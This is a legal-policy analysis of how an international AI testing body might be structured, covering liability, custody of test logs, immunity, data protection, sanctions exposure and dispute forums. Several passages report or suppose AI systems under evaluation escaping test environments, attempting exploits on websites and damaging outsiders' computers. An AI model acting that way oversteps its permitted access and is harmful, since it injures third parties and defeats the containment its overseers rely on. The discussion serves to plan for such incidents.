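An informal network compares well with the other forms in its ability to pay. If a developer signs a binding contract with the British government, the government can pay almost any judgment, whereas a new treaty organisation might have little beyond a year's contributions. A Swiss association is no safer, because its members normally owe nothing beyond what its articles require. A hosted body falls in between, because its host may have large reserves but might not be willing to spend them on the evaluator's mistakes.

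The developer can also reduce the possible loss by keeping the weights on its own servers during the test. The liability clause then has to cover only leaked results and damage the model causes during a test, and a small organisation has a better chance of finding insurance for those.

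## Who holds the data and who can demand it

After a test, the evaluator has its questions, a log of everything the model wrote, and notes on which prompts got past the model's safeguards. It needs to protect this material even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

The access agreement can settle who owns this material. Typically the evaluator would own its questions and its report, though it may store them on servers rented from a cloud company that owns none of the contents. Neither owning records nor storing them entitles anyone to refuse an official demand for them. An ordinary company, for example, must produce its own emails when a court orders it to.

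The evaluator's legal form largely determines who can refuse demands for information about its tests. Suppose a criminal later uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer and asks the court for a subpoena ordering the evaluator to produce evidence. The police want to search the evaluator's servers. A journalist wants to know whether the testers had noticed the danger, and files a freedom-of-information request with one of the governments backing the evaluator.

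| Form | Subpoena or search | Freedom-of-information request |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | It can refuse in states that have made its archives inviolable | National laws normally don't apply to it, though it may have its own disclosure policy |
| Informal network | Each member answers under its own country's law | Possible wherever the law covers a member institute |
| Hosted body | The host can refuse wherever its own archives are inviolable | As for a treaty organisation, under the host's policy |
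| Private-law body | It must normally comply unless the host state has made its archives inviolable | Usually not possible, unless public control or funding brings it under the law |

An informal network is the most exposed to demands for disclosure, because a document that ten institutes share is subject to the laws of ten jurisdictions. The British and American institutes are both part of government, so their countries' freedom-of-information laws apply to them. Officials, not the developer, decide whether to withhold trade secrets, and a court or tribunal can overrule them. In Britain, officials must also weigh the public interest before withholding information merely because its release would harm a company commercially. A developer could limit the risk by insisting that only the institute that ran the test keeps the raw logs and that the others get a summary.

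### What inviolability covers

Section 4 of the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities makes the UN's archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it" inviolable wherever they are. If the UN hosted the evaluator, it could therefore refuse to give the logs to the hospital or the police in any state that had joined the convention, though it could also choose to help them. The hospital has a fair reason for wanting the logs, and an evaluator that always refused would soon look as if it were shielding the companies it tests.

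The 1946 text doesn't mention computers, but the template that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses for its immunities agreements defines archives to include computer data, recordings and anything that staff hold because of their official duties. The organisation and the state can also agree to add other material. The founders of an AI evaluator could use a similar clause to name model weights and test logs, to avoid disputes over whether these count as documents.

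Inviolability binds only the states that have granted it, and it gives little protection to documents that the organisation has passed on. In a dispute connected with the Tin Council's collapse, the House of Lords held that a document loses its protection when someone with authority gives it to an outsider, but not when it is stolen. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court let a party rely on an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had published, because nobody had shown that it came from the archive of the embassy in London. If the evaluator sends its report to the developer and to ten governments, the hospital can ask any of them for it. Each government may have its own grounds for refusing, but it can no longer rely on the inviolability of the evaluator's archives.

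An evaluator's data are harder to protect on a cloud company's servers. The files still belong to the evaluator, which gives them good protection on paper, but the police would probably serve their order on the cloud company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control, even if they store them abroad. A provider that ignores such an order faces penalties, and a court may forbid it to tell the customer. The contract can oblige the provider to object and to pass the demand on to the evaluator where it lawfully can. Encryption helps more if only the evaluator has the keys, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. It protects data less well while a model is running than in storage, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the data to use them.

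### How the chemical weapons body keeps companies' secrets

The OPCW has the most developed rules of any agency that must see commercial secrets without leaking them. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, many of them private, to check that they are not making weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the protection of secrets in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, separately from its clause on legal capacity.

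Much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex limits what the OPCW can collect and how it stores it. The OPCW may require only the minimum data it needs to do its job on time. Inspectors may not keep records of things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. The inspected state can point out equipment or papers that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can be kept there under lock and key, and as far as possible the secretariat stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

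Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could harm that state or the working of the Convention. Confidential information has three levels of classification, from "restricted" to "highly protected". In 2024 the secretariat added the label "OPCW OFFICIAL" for all unclassified information (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). Staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and governments that receive it must handle it according to its classification level.

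The OPCW's staff have strict confidentiality duties. Every job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after the job ends, and the treaty's own ban on disclosure continues after that without a time limit. The OPCW must notify a country's government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that country. An AI evaluator would want to add rules on later employment, because a secrecy agreement doesn't stop a tester from joining a rival developer, and it is hard to prove what somebody remembers.

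If a government alleges a leak, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The Director-General disciplines staff who have broken the rules and, in serious cases, may waive their immunity so that a national court can deal with them. The annex does not specify which country's court. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW listed this question for discussion, including what to do if two countries claimed jurisdiction. It also listed proposals on compensation for losses.

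For a company, the main weakness of the OPCW's rules is compensation. Under the confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when members of its secretariat breach confidentiality. A chemical firm whose process leaked might be able to sue the employee if the employee's immunity were waived, but few inspectors could pay for a lost trade secret. The International Seabed Authority, however, is liable to its contractors for the actual damage such a breach causes. An AI developer should ask for the Seabed Authority's rule on liability and the OPCW's rules on almost everything else.

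### A commission that rehearses

The annex also provides for a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality between a member state and the OPCW. According to the OPCW, member states later widened the commission's remit to include disputes between two states that both choose it and cases referred by the conference of all member states. The commission has 20 seats, and its members serve in a personal capacity for at most three two-year terms. Their backgrounds include law, data security and the chemical industry. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has acted as the commission's registry under a 1998 agreement, so that the OPCW's secretariat doesn't run cases in which it may be the accused.

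As of May 2016, nobody had brought a dispute to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission (OPCW, 2016), and it has probably not received one since. In May 2024 the OPCW's deputy head, Odette Melono, spoke of the commission's readiness "in the event of a dispute", and its members spent part of that year's meeting on a mock case of conciliation and arbitration. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* lists operating procedures and early meeting reports but no decisions.

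The lack of complaints is weak evidence that companies have had nothing to complain about, because a company has no access to the commission. It has to persuade its government to take up the case, and a government may not want to do that to an arms-control body it values. Defenders of the regime can still argue that careful handling has prevented serious leaks and that governments settle small ones quietly. The founders of an AI body could let developers bring cases themselves, as seabed contractors can.

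In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW counted 10 incidents in which member states made errors in handling confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and attributed the fall to training (OPCW, 2025). Governments thus continue to make errors even under rules this strict. The OPCW has a secure electronic system for exchanging documents with member states and its designated laboratories, but states may deliver information by other approved means (OPCW, 2025).

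Outsiders are a bigger worry. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it had caught with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters. The OPCW's annual report describes a high volume of attempted cyberattacks in 2024, many of them sophisticated and aimed at particular staff members. After an intrusion into the main building in December 2021, the organisation began to strengthen its doors and gates, but it still needed €6 million to meet the UN's minimum standards for physical security. Outsiders would probably try at least as hard to steal the weights of a leading AI model as a file on a chemical plant, and an evaluator in its first year would have to raise a similar sum before it could responsibly store them.

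### Personal data from Europe

Some of the evaluator's records will contain information about people. Testers may use real conversations, and a model can repeat personal details from its training data. If the records come from an institute or company in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts where they can be sent.

The GDPR treats sending personal data to an international organisation much like sending them to a foreign country, even if the organisation's office is in Munich or The Hague. There are three main routes:

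- **Adequacy.** The European Commission decides that the organisation protects data about as well as EU law does. Data can then flow without further permission.
- **Safeguards.** The sender and the organisation agree on binding protections, for example in standard contract clauses or a legal instrument between public bodies. People must have enforceable rights under them, which is awkward for an organisation with immunity from lawsuits.
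- **Exceptions.** The sender relies on the person's explicit consent, an important public interest or another listed ground. Regulators interpret these narrowly, so they suit occasional transfers better than a steady supply of test logs.

In July 2025 the European Patent Organisation became the first international organisation to receive an adequacy decision from the European Commission. The organisation is a treaty body that grants patents and has 39 member states. It handles the names and addresses of inventors and their lawyers, and exchanges files with national patent offices. Those offices can now send it personal data from the EU without setting up safeguards for each transfer. The Commission based its decision on the organisation's own data protection rules, in force since 2022, and on its arrangements for supervision and redress. The organisation kept its immunities and did not become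 subject to the GDPR.

The decision covers only the Patent Organisation, so an AI evaluator couldn't rely on it. But it shows that an organisation with immunity can qualify for adequacy if it gives people another way to enforce their rights. The Patent Organisation had existed for almost 50 years and still needed more than three years under its new rules to get the decision, so a new evaluator should expect to start with contractual safeguards.

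A private-law body has an advantage in receiving personal data from the EU. Switzerland has had an EU adequacy decision since 2000, so an ordinary Swiss association can receive this data from the day it is founded. But the Swiss data protection act doesn't apply to institutions that have immunity from jurisdiction under the Host State Act. An association that later obtained this immunity would probably lose the benefit of the adequacy decision and need safeguards of its own. In an informal network, each transfer goes to a member institute, so the rules depend on that institute's country.

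### When the supplier is the problem

An organisation can have all these legal protections and still lose access to its email. The International Criminal Court, a treaty organisation in The Hague, has extensive immunities in its member states, but the United States is not a member. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions over the Court's investigations of Americans and citizens of certain allies, and the US Treasury put the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list.

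That May, news reports said that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* says Microsoft blocked him. Microsoft denied this. According to TechSpot, the company said it valued its relationship with the Court and that nothing prevented it from serving the Court then or in the foreseeable future. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a sanctioned official can lose an account while the Court's own contract continues. It remains unclear who disconnected Khan and on whose instructions.

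In autumn 2025, the International Criminal Court announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change affected about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the Court's Registrar, wanted more technological independence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (Brussels Signal, 2025). By September 2026, the Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, found emergency solutions for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance in case its payroll failed (Nieuws.nl, *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026).

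The Court took these precautions before the United States put the Court itself on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans must freeze any of the Court's property they hold, and may not supply it with goods or services without a licence. The Treasury issued four general licences at the same time. The broadest, for ongoing operations and winding down, ends on 7 April 2027. Another covers internet communications such as email, web hosting and video calls. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes the scholar Peter Harrell, who sees that licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's case for giving up American technology.

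Microsoft may well be right that it could go on serving the Court, but it now needs a licence to do so, which the US government can withdraw. The US government did not have to search the Court's archives or challenge its immunities to gain this power. The sanctions also affect people's personal lives. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the Court, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands, along with services from Amazon and Google.

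An AI evaluator would find it harder to change suppliers than the Court did. Office software has substitutes, and the Court switched in about a year. Testing a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, most of which American companies design, and three American companies have about 70% of Europe's cloud market. A treaty seat in Geneva or The Hague wouldn't remove the evaluator's dependence on these companies. The evaluator could spread its work across suppliers in several countries and keep a copy of its records on its own machines. It could also ask its host government to promise replacement computing power in the headquarters agreement, which would cost the host little unless the evaluator needed it.

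### What AI verification would need to store

An agency that checks whether states obey an AI agreement would hold much more data than an evaluator that tests one model at a time. Under recent proposals, it would collect data on most of the world's advanced chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The agency's files would therefore cover universities and small firms as well as the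 leading developers. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but accepts that risk on the grounds that the race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite concern, which is how to check compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential. It describes six largely separate layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but they produce records that could ruin somebody's life if they leaked. Inviolable archives would matter more for a list of whistleblowers than for almost anything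 else the agency held. The international register of serious AI incidents that scientists asked for in October 2026 would create a similar need on a smaller scale, since companies would have to describe their own failures in it.

Several designs reduce what the agency has to see. The table draws on Baker and colleagues and on an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

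| Design | What it checks | What the agency need not hold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that report their own location | Whether chips are where their owner declared them | Detailed plans of data centres, since a rough location may do | Someone could extract a chip's secret key and fake the report |
| Limits on data flowing in and out of a group of chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Any code or model | Inspectors still need physical access |
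| Re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that all sides trust | Whether the owner described the job truthfully | A lasting copy of the code and data | No such data centre exists yet |
| A sealed environment on the chip that runs only code both sides approved | Whether a model passes a test | The weights, while the developer never sees the questions | Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state |

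The sealed environment would suit the evaluator best. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the result comes out. If it worked as intended, a subpoena to the evaluator would yield only a score and a report, because the evaluator would never have held anything else. Much of the argument about ownership and inviolability would then be limited to those short documents.

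That is still some way off. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues found a year later that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. This is probably true, but an agency founded soon would then see more secrets than one founded later, and would need strong legal protection from the start. A partial substitute that needs no new chips is the chemical inspectors' practice of leaving sensitive papers locked up at the plant. An evaluator could keep its detailed logs in a sealed room at the developer's offices, with a lock that neither side can open alone, and take away only its findings. The developer's own courts would then have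 jurisdiction over the logs, so the hospital could still ask for them.

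## Where disputes go and when the body can be sued

The hospital in the last example wanted only evidence from the evaluator. Someone the evaluator has harmed will want compensation, and will need a court or tribunal with the power to order it.

Suppose one test goes wrong in several ways. An AI agent gets out of the test environment and wipes an outside company's records. Someone leaks the results to one of the developer's competitors. The evaluator dismisses a tester for the leak, who denies being responsible. The government of the country where the company kept its records believes the evaluator has broken an agreement with it. The table shows where each claimant would normally take their claim.

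| Claimant | Treaty organisation | Informal network | Hosted body | Private-law body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Negotiation, then arbitration if both sides agree to it | The International Court of Justice or arbitration, against the state whose institute ran the test, if both states accept | Negotiation or arbitration with the host | The courts of the body's home country, or arbitration |
| Developer | Arbitration under the access agreement | The court or arbitrators named in its contract with the institute | Arbitration with the host | The court or arbitrators named in the contract |
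| Injured outsider | The organisation's own claims process, or a national court if it waives immunity | The courts of the institute's country | The host's claims process, or a national court if the host waives immunity | An ordinary court, unless the body has immunity there |
| Staff member | An international administrative tribunal | The employment courts of the institute's country | The host's staff tribunal | The employment courts of the host state, or a tribunal if the body has immunity |

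The informal network seems the best form for an outsider, because most governments can be sued in their own courts, though with limits. The US Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many negligence claims against the federal government, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake was made in the United States. If the American institute ran the test and the company was in Germany, the company couldn't use the Act. A German court might also have to respect the immunity of the United States as a foreign state.

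### Why the International Court of Justice can't hear the case

The government can't take the evaluator to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 34 of the Court's Statute, only states can be parties to contentious cases, which end in a binding judgment. The rule goes back to 1920, when governments drafted a statute for the Court's predecessor with disputes between states in mind. Amending the rule would require ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

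One government can sometimes sue another over what it did inside an organisation. In 2011 the International Court of Justice held that Greece had broken an agreement with what is now North Macedonia by objecting to that country's admission to NATO, even though NATO's members had made the decision jointly. But both states must accept the Court's jurisdiction. Of the nine countries in the Network, the United States, France, Singapore and South Korea have no general acceptance of that jurisdiction in force, so a claim against one of them would need a treaty clause or a special agreement.

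Advisory opinions fill part of the gap. They answer legal questions from international bodies, and nobody is formally a party. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialised agencies may ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about their own activities. The Court enforced this limit in 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the agency's work. WAICO could ask only if the Assembly authorised it, as it has authorised the IAEA. An evaluator inside the UN could try to persuade the Assembly to ask on its behalf.

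States can agree in advance to treat an advisory opinion as binding. Under section 30 of the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, the UN and a member state that disagree about the convention must accept the opinion of the International Court of Justice as decisive. In 1999 the Court gave an opinion under this section about a UN expert whom companies had sued in Malaysia.

Arbitration is open to more organisations, because it needs only a clause in the headquarters agreement or another treaty, such as the one in the UN's agreement with the United States. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York, and the US government argued that it was too early for arbitration. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate, and the Court held in April 1988 that it did.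 Two months later a federal judge ruled that the law didn't apply to the mission, and the government did not appeal.

An evaluator could name the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to settle disputes under its agreements with governments and its contracts with developers. The court handles disputes involving states, international organisations and private entities (PCA, 2025). A few treaties provide a specialised forum, such as the seabed disputes chamber or the chemical weapons confidentiality commission, but founders who want the evaluator to start quickly would probably do better with an existing institution.

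### Waivers and arbitration clauses

The access agreement matters more to the developer than any treaty. The UN's standard contract terms send disputes to arbitration if the parties can't settle them amicably, and a developer could expect a similar clause from a treaty organisation.

A developer that wins an arbitration against an evaluator may still not be paid. Immunity from lawsuits and immunity from enforcement are separate, and under section 2 of the 1946 convention no waiver of immunity extends to enforcement. If the evaluator had immunity on these terms, the developer could not seize its bank account. Most organisations pay awards because they need suppliers to trust them, but the Tin Council left three unpaid.

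An organisation can waive its immunity for a particular dispute, or its founders can write exceptions into the treaty. The treaty that created the European Space Agency (ESA) provides for both. It obliges ESA's Council to waive immunity whenever relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. It also lets people hurt in an accident with an ESA vehicle sue in an ordinary court, and allows the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. The vehicle exception is a good model for AI. States accepted it because road accidents are predictable and insurable, and happen to people who have no contract with the agency. The founders of a body that tests AI systems could add a similar exception for damage that a system under test does to an outsider's computers.

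Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, points out in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal* (2026) that treaties for development banks generally don't grant immunity from lawsuits, and instead specify where people can sue. The World Bank's charter, for example, allows suits against the bank in certain courts. But since 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington has read that as a waiver of immunity only for lawsuits whose availability helps the bank do its work. Under this reading, a bondholder can sue, because nobody would buy the bonds otherwise, but an employee can't. An exception to immunity for test accidents should therefore name the people it is meant to help.

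### The argument over immunity

Defenders of immunity worry most about interference by the host state's courts. If ten governments share an evaluator based in one of their countries, that country's judges could order it to stop a test, publish a report or reinstate a tester, and the other nine governments would have no say. August Reinisch, who prepared the International Law Commission's work on these disputes, gives independent functioning and "preventing undue influence of individual States through their courts" as the two main reasons for immunity (Reinisch (2025), in *Third report on the settlement of disputes*).

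Critics reply that the person harmed had no say either. Oyarzábal notes that immunity is also one-sided, because an organisation can still sue in the courts where nobody can sue it. Malaysia's delegate told the UN's legal committee in 2024 that immunity was crucial for organisations but "must not be used to obstruct access to justice."

Under the usual compromise, organisations may keep a broad immunity because they provide another way to settle disputes. *International Organisations Immunity from jurisdiction* (2002) describes this as the dominant theory. The theory is weakest when that alternative is poor or missing, and courts have treated this problem differently in three cases from the last thirty years.

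**Waite and Kennedy v. Germany (1999).** Two British programmers worked for years at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, under contracts with foreign firms that hired them out. They argued that a German law on temporary work had made them ESA employees. The German employment courts refused to decide this because ESA claimed immunity, and the two men complained that Germany had denied them a hearing.

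The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted the argument of immunity's defenders that immunity protects organisations from "unilateral interference by individual governments". But it added that states can't escape their human rights duties by handing work to an organisation, and that a "material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. It found that they could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which is independent of the agency, or sued the firms that had hired them out.

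The alternatives to court were weaker than this suggests, because the Appeals Board hears staff members and the dispute was about whether the men were staff. The European Court left that question to the Board, so it upheld the immunity without knowing whether the Board would have heard them. An evaluator that relies on contractors and borrowed staff would create the same doubt.

National courts have sometimes applied the test more strictly. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a case brought by a former employee. The organisation had an appeals commission, but a lower court had found it too dependent on the governments that appointed its members for short terms. In 2013, however, the European Court rejected a complaint by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, after Dutch courts had not allowed the relatives to sue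 the UN. It held that the lack of any other way to pursue their claim did not automatically defeat the UN's immunity. The case concerned a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council's authority, so a court might be less lenient with a body that tests software.

**The Haiti cholera claims.** In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a UN peacekeeping camp whose sewage had reached a river that people drank from. Peacekeepers from Nepal had probably brought the disease. It infected about 800,000 people and killed nearly 10,000. In November 2011, about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation.

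Section 29 of the 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle disputes "of a private law character". In February 2013 the UN replied that the claims were not receivable under that section because deciding them would require it to review political and policy matters. The UN's agreement with Haiti also provided for a standing claims commission, but nobody had ever set one up. The victims sued in New York and argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity because it had not complied with section 29. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in August 2016, holding that the immunity in section 2 does not depend on compliance with section 29.

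In December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised to Haitians, and the UN announced a plan to raise $400 million for sanitation and for the people affected. Governments contributed only a small part of the money. The case strongly supports the critics of immunity. Defenders assume that a duty to provide another remedy will balance the immunity, but the UN itself decided whether that duty applied, and no court would review its decision. A UN-hosted evaluator that damaged a hospital's computers could similarly argue that its choice of safety precautions was a policy matter.

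Victims have done better when their government took up their claims. In 1965 the UN paid Belgium $1.5 million to settle claims by Belgians over its operation in the Congo. Haiti's government did not press its citizens' claims in the same way, possibly because it relied on the peacekeepers.

**Jam v. IFC (2019).** The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Budha Ismail Jam and other local fishermen and farmers complained that the plant had polluted the air and water. The IFC's internal watchdog found that the IFC had not supervised the project properly, but the watchdog could not order compensation. The villagers sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters.

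The IFC relied on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives designated organisations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments could rarely be sued, but since 1976 a US statute has allowed lawsuits over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the organisations' immunity had narrowed in the same way. Justice Breyer dissented, warning that the ruling would create uncertainty for organisations involved in finance, whose core work is arguably commercial (Cleary Gottlieb's *The scope of immunity for international organizations comes under scrutiny*).

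The villagers still lost, because a claim falls within the commercial exception only if it is based on activity with a close enough link to the United States. In February 2020 the trial judge held that the core of the complaint was the IFC's failure to make sure that the plant in India operated properly. In August the judge refused to let the villagers amend their complaint (D.C. District Court, 2020), because the new version would have failed for the same reason. The D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with both decisions. On 25 April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

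The Jam case partly supports each side. It weakens the fear that narrower immunity would lead to many successful lawsuits, at least for projects abroad. But the villagers spent seven years arguing about whether a court could hear their case, and no judge ever decided whether the IFC had done anything wrong.

An AI evaluator could be more exposed than the IFC. If it charged developers for tests and ran them from a data centre in Virginia, a company injured by a mistake could argue that both the mistake and the commercial activity took place in the United States. If it ran them from Geneva, an American victim would find it harder to sue. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a lawsuit against Ethiopia over spyware on a computer in Maryland, because the exception to immunity for injuries requires the entire wrong to occur in the United States and the hacking had begun abroad. None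 of this applies to the UN, whose broader immunity comes from the 1946 convention.

### What the International Law Commission recommends

The International Law Commission took up these disputes in 2022. It first planned to cover only "international" disputes, meaning mainly those with states and other organisations, but dropped the word from the title in 2023 to include claims by private parties, which Oyarzábal observes are far more common. The Commission adopted the complete set of 12 draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026 and the commentaries on 23 July (International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026)). The guidelines will be only a recommendation even when final, and their wording could still change because governments and organisations normally comment before the Commission revises such a text on second reading.

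The definition of an international organisation is close to the one in the Commission's 2011 articles, but also requires the body to have at least one organ that can express a will distinct from its members'. Both definitions exclude the Network and an ordinary Swiss association. A "private party" is any person or entity other than a state or an international organisation, so the term includes a developer, a hospital and a dismissed tester.

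For disputes with states and other organisations, the guidelines recommend settlement in good faith and wider access to arbitration and courts. The guidelines on private parties were harder to agree on. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explains the compromises behind the main ones:

- **Choice of method (guideline 8).** The parties should settle disputes by appropriate means, with regard to any disparity between them. The drafters had both directions in mind, which is sensible for AI, because a leading developer could easily be richer than the evaluator.
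- **Immunity (guideline 9).** An organisation's immunity "is to be respected". Some members wanted "shall" and others "should", and this phrase was the compromise.
- **Other remedies (guideline 10).** Organisations must try to settle disputes and provide appropriate ways of doing so. The duty concerns their efforts and doesn't guarantee a result.
- **Access to justice (guideline 11).** Courts or "reasonable alternative means" should be more widely accessible. The alternatives may include arbitration and staff tribunals. They must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice.

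Guideline 12 adds that any tribunal-like process must meet the requirements of human rights and the rule of law.

Guideline 10 is broader than section 29 of the 1946 convention because it covers more than contracts and other private-law disputes. The UN's reason for rejecting the Haitian claims would therefore not exclude a claim from the guideline. A victim whom an organisation ignored would have a stronger argument than the Haitians had, but would still have no court to hear it, because the guidelines don't make immunity conditional on providing a remedy and the drafters did not mean to suggest that organisations must waive immunity.

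Oyarzábal had wanted the text to state outright that private parties' right of access to justice "shall be respected". He also doubts that arbitration helps most claimants. Austria told the Commission that private parties hardly ever arbitrate against international organisations because of the cost, and two UN bodies raised similar concerns. Internal claims panels are cheaper, but the organisation sets them up and sometimes chooses their members. This suggests that the evaluator should offer arbitration to developers, who can afford it, and a free claims panel to small outsiders, with an outside body appointing most of the panel's members.

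### Staff tribunals

A treaty organisation's staff usually can't go to the local employment court, so the organisation gives them access to an administrative tribunal, a standing court for employment disputes. The UN has had a two-level system since 2009. Smaller organisations often join the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears cases from more than fifty of them. A new evaluator could join too and avoid the expense of finding judges. The ILO tribunal also accepts some bodies that are not intergovernmental, if they are clearly international, have immunity and don't have to apply national law to their staff. The Global Fund, for example, has used it. An ordinary association without immunity wouldn't meet these conditions, but its staff could go to an employment court instead.

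When one organisation hosts another body, it can be unclear which of them a staff member should complain against. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency in Rome, hosted the Global Mechanism, a unit that raises money to fight desertification. After the unit's director decided not to renew an employee's contract, the ILO tribunal ordered the Fund to pay about two years' salary and damages. The Fund objected that the unit answered to the parties to the desertification treaty, not to the Fund. In a 2012 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction because the unit had no power of its own to make contracts and the employee worked for the Fund. An organisation that hosts an evaluator should therefore expect to pay for mistakes made by the evaluator's director, even if the founding decision lets the director act independently.

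The same case exposed an imbalance, since the Fund could ask the International Court of Justice for a review and the employee could not. The ILO abolished that procedure in 2016. Fife traces the word "disparity" in guideline 8 to a judge's declaration in the case.

Staff tribunals normally exclude contractors and people on loan. A tester on loan from the Japanese institute would usually keep an employer in Japan and could sue there over pay or dismissal. An independent contractor would need an arbitration clause. The founders should settle this before the evaluator hires anybody, so that nobody ends up like the two programmers in Darmstadt.

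### When a test damages an outsider

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems under evaluation reached outsiders' computers, and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such an event to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers (quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

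The loss may be small. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that nobody's private data was accessed on its site, so a claimant in its position might ask only for the cost of investigating. Few people would pay for arbitration to recover a few days of staff time. A company that lost its customer records would have a much larger claim, but it would have no contract with the evaluator and therefore no arbitration clause.

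The injured company would probably sue the developer first, because the developer has money and no immunity. The developer would argue that the evaluator controlled the test and, if held liable anyway, would try to recover the money from the evaluator. Because of the evaluator's immunity, much of the loss may fall on the developer or a testing contractor unless the access agreement requires the evaluator to reimburse them. A developer that understood this would ask for such a clause, backed by insurance, before agreeing to a test outside its own premises.

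If the damaged computers belonged to a foreign government, that government could also make a claim under international law. The Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations set out two conditions:

1. **The conduct must be the organisation's.** What its staff and other agents do in their official capacity counts, even if they exceed their instructions. If a government lends it a tester, the tester's conduct counts as the organisation's when the organisation has effective control over it. No rule deals specifically with an AI agent that ignores its instructions. A tribunal would probably treat the agent as equipment and look at how people set up and supervised the test.
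2. **The conduct must break an international obligation.** This is harder to show. France considers that a cyber intrusion attributable to a foreign state can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doubts that international law has a separate rule of this kind. Neither view was formed with an accident during a safety test in mind. Founders could avoid the argument by writing a duty to contain systems under test into the evaluator's treaty or its agreements with governments.

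If both conditions are met, the organisation must make full reparation, usually by paying compensation. Its members are not responsible merely for belonging to it, much as the Tin Council's members did not owe its debts. They can be responsible if they knowingly helped with the wrongful act or used the organisation to get round an obligation of their own. For example, a government that had promised its neighbours not to run tests on the open internet could not avoid responsibility by getting the evaluator to run them.

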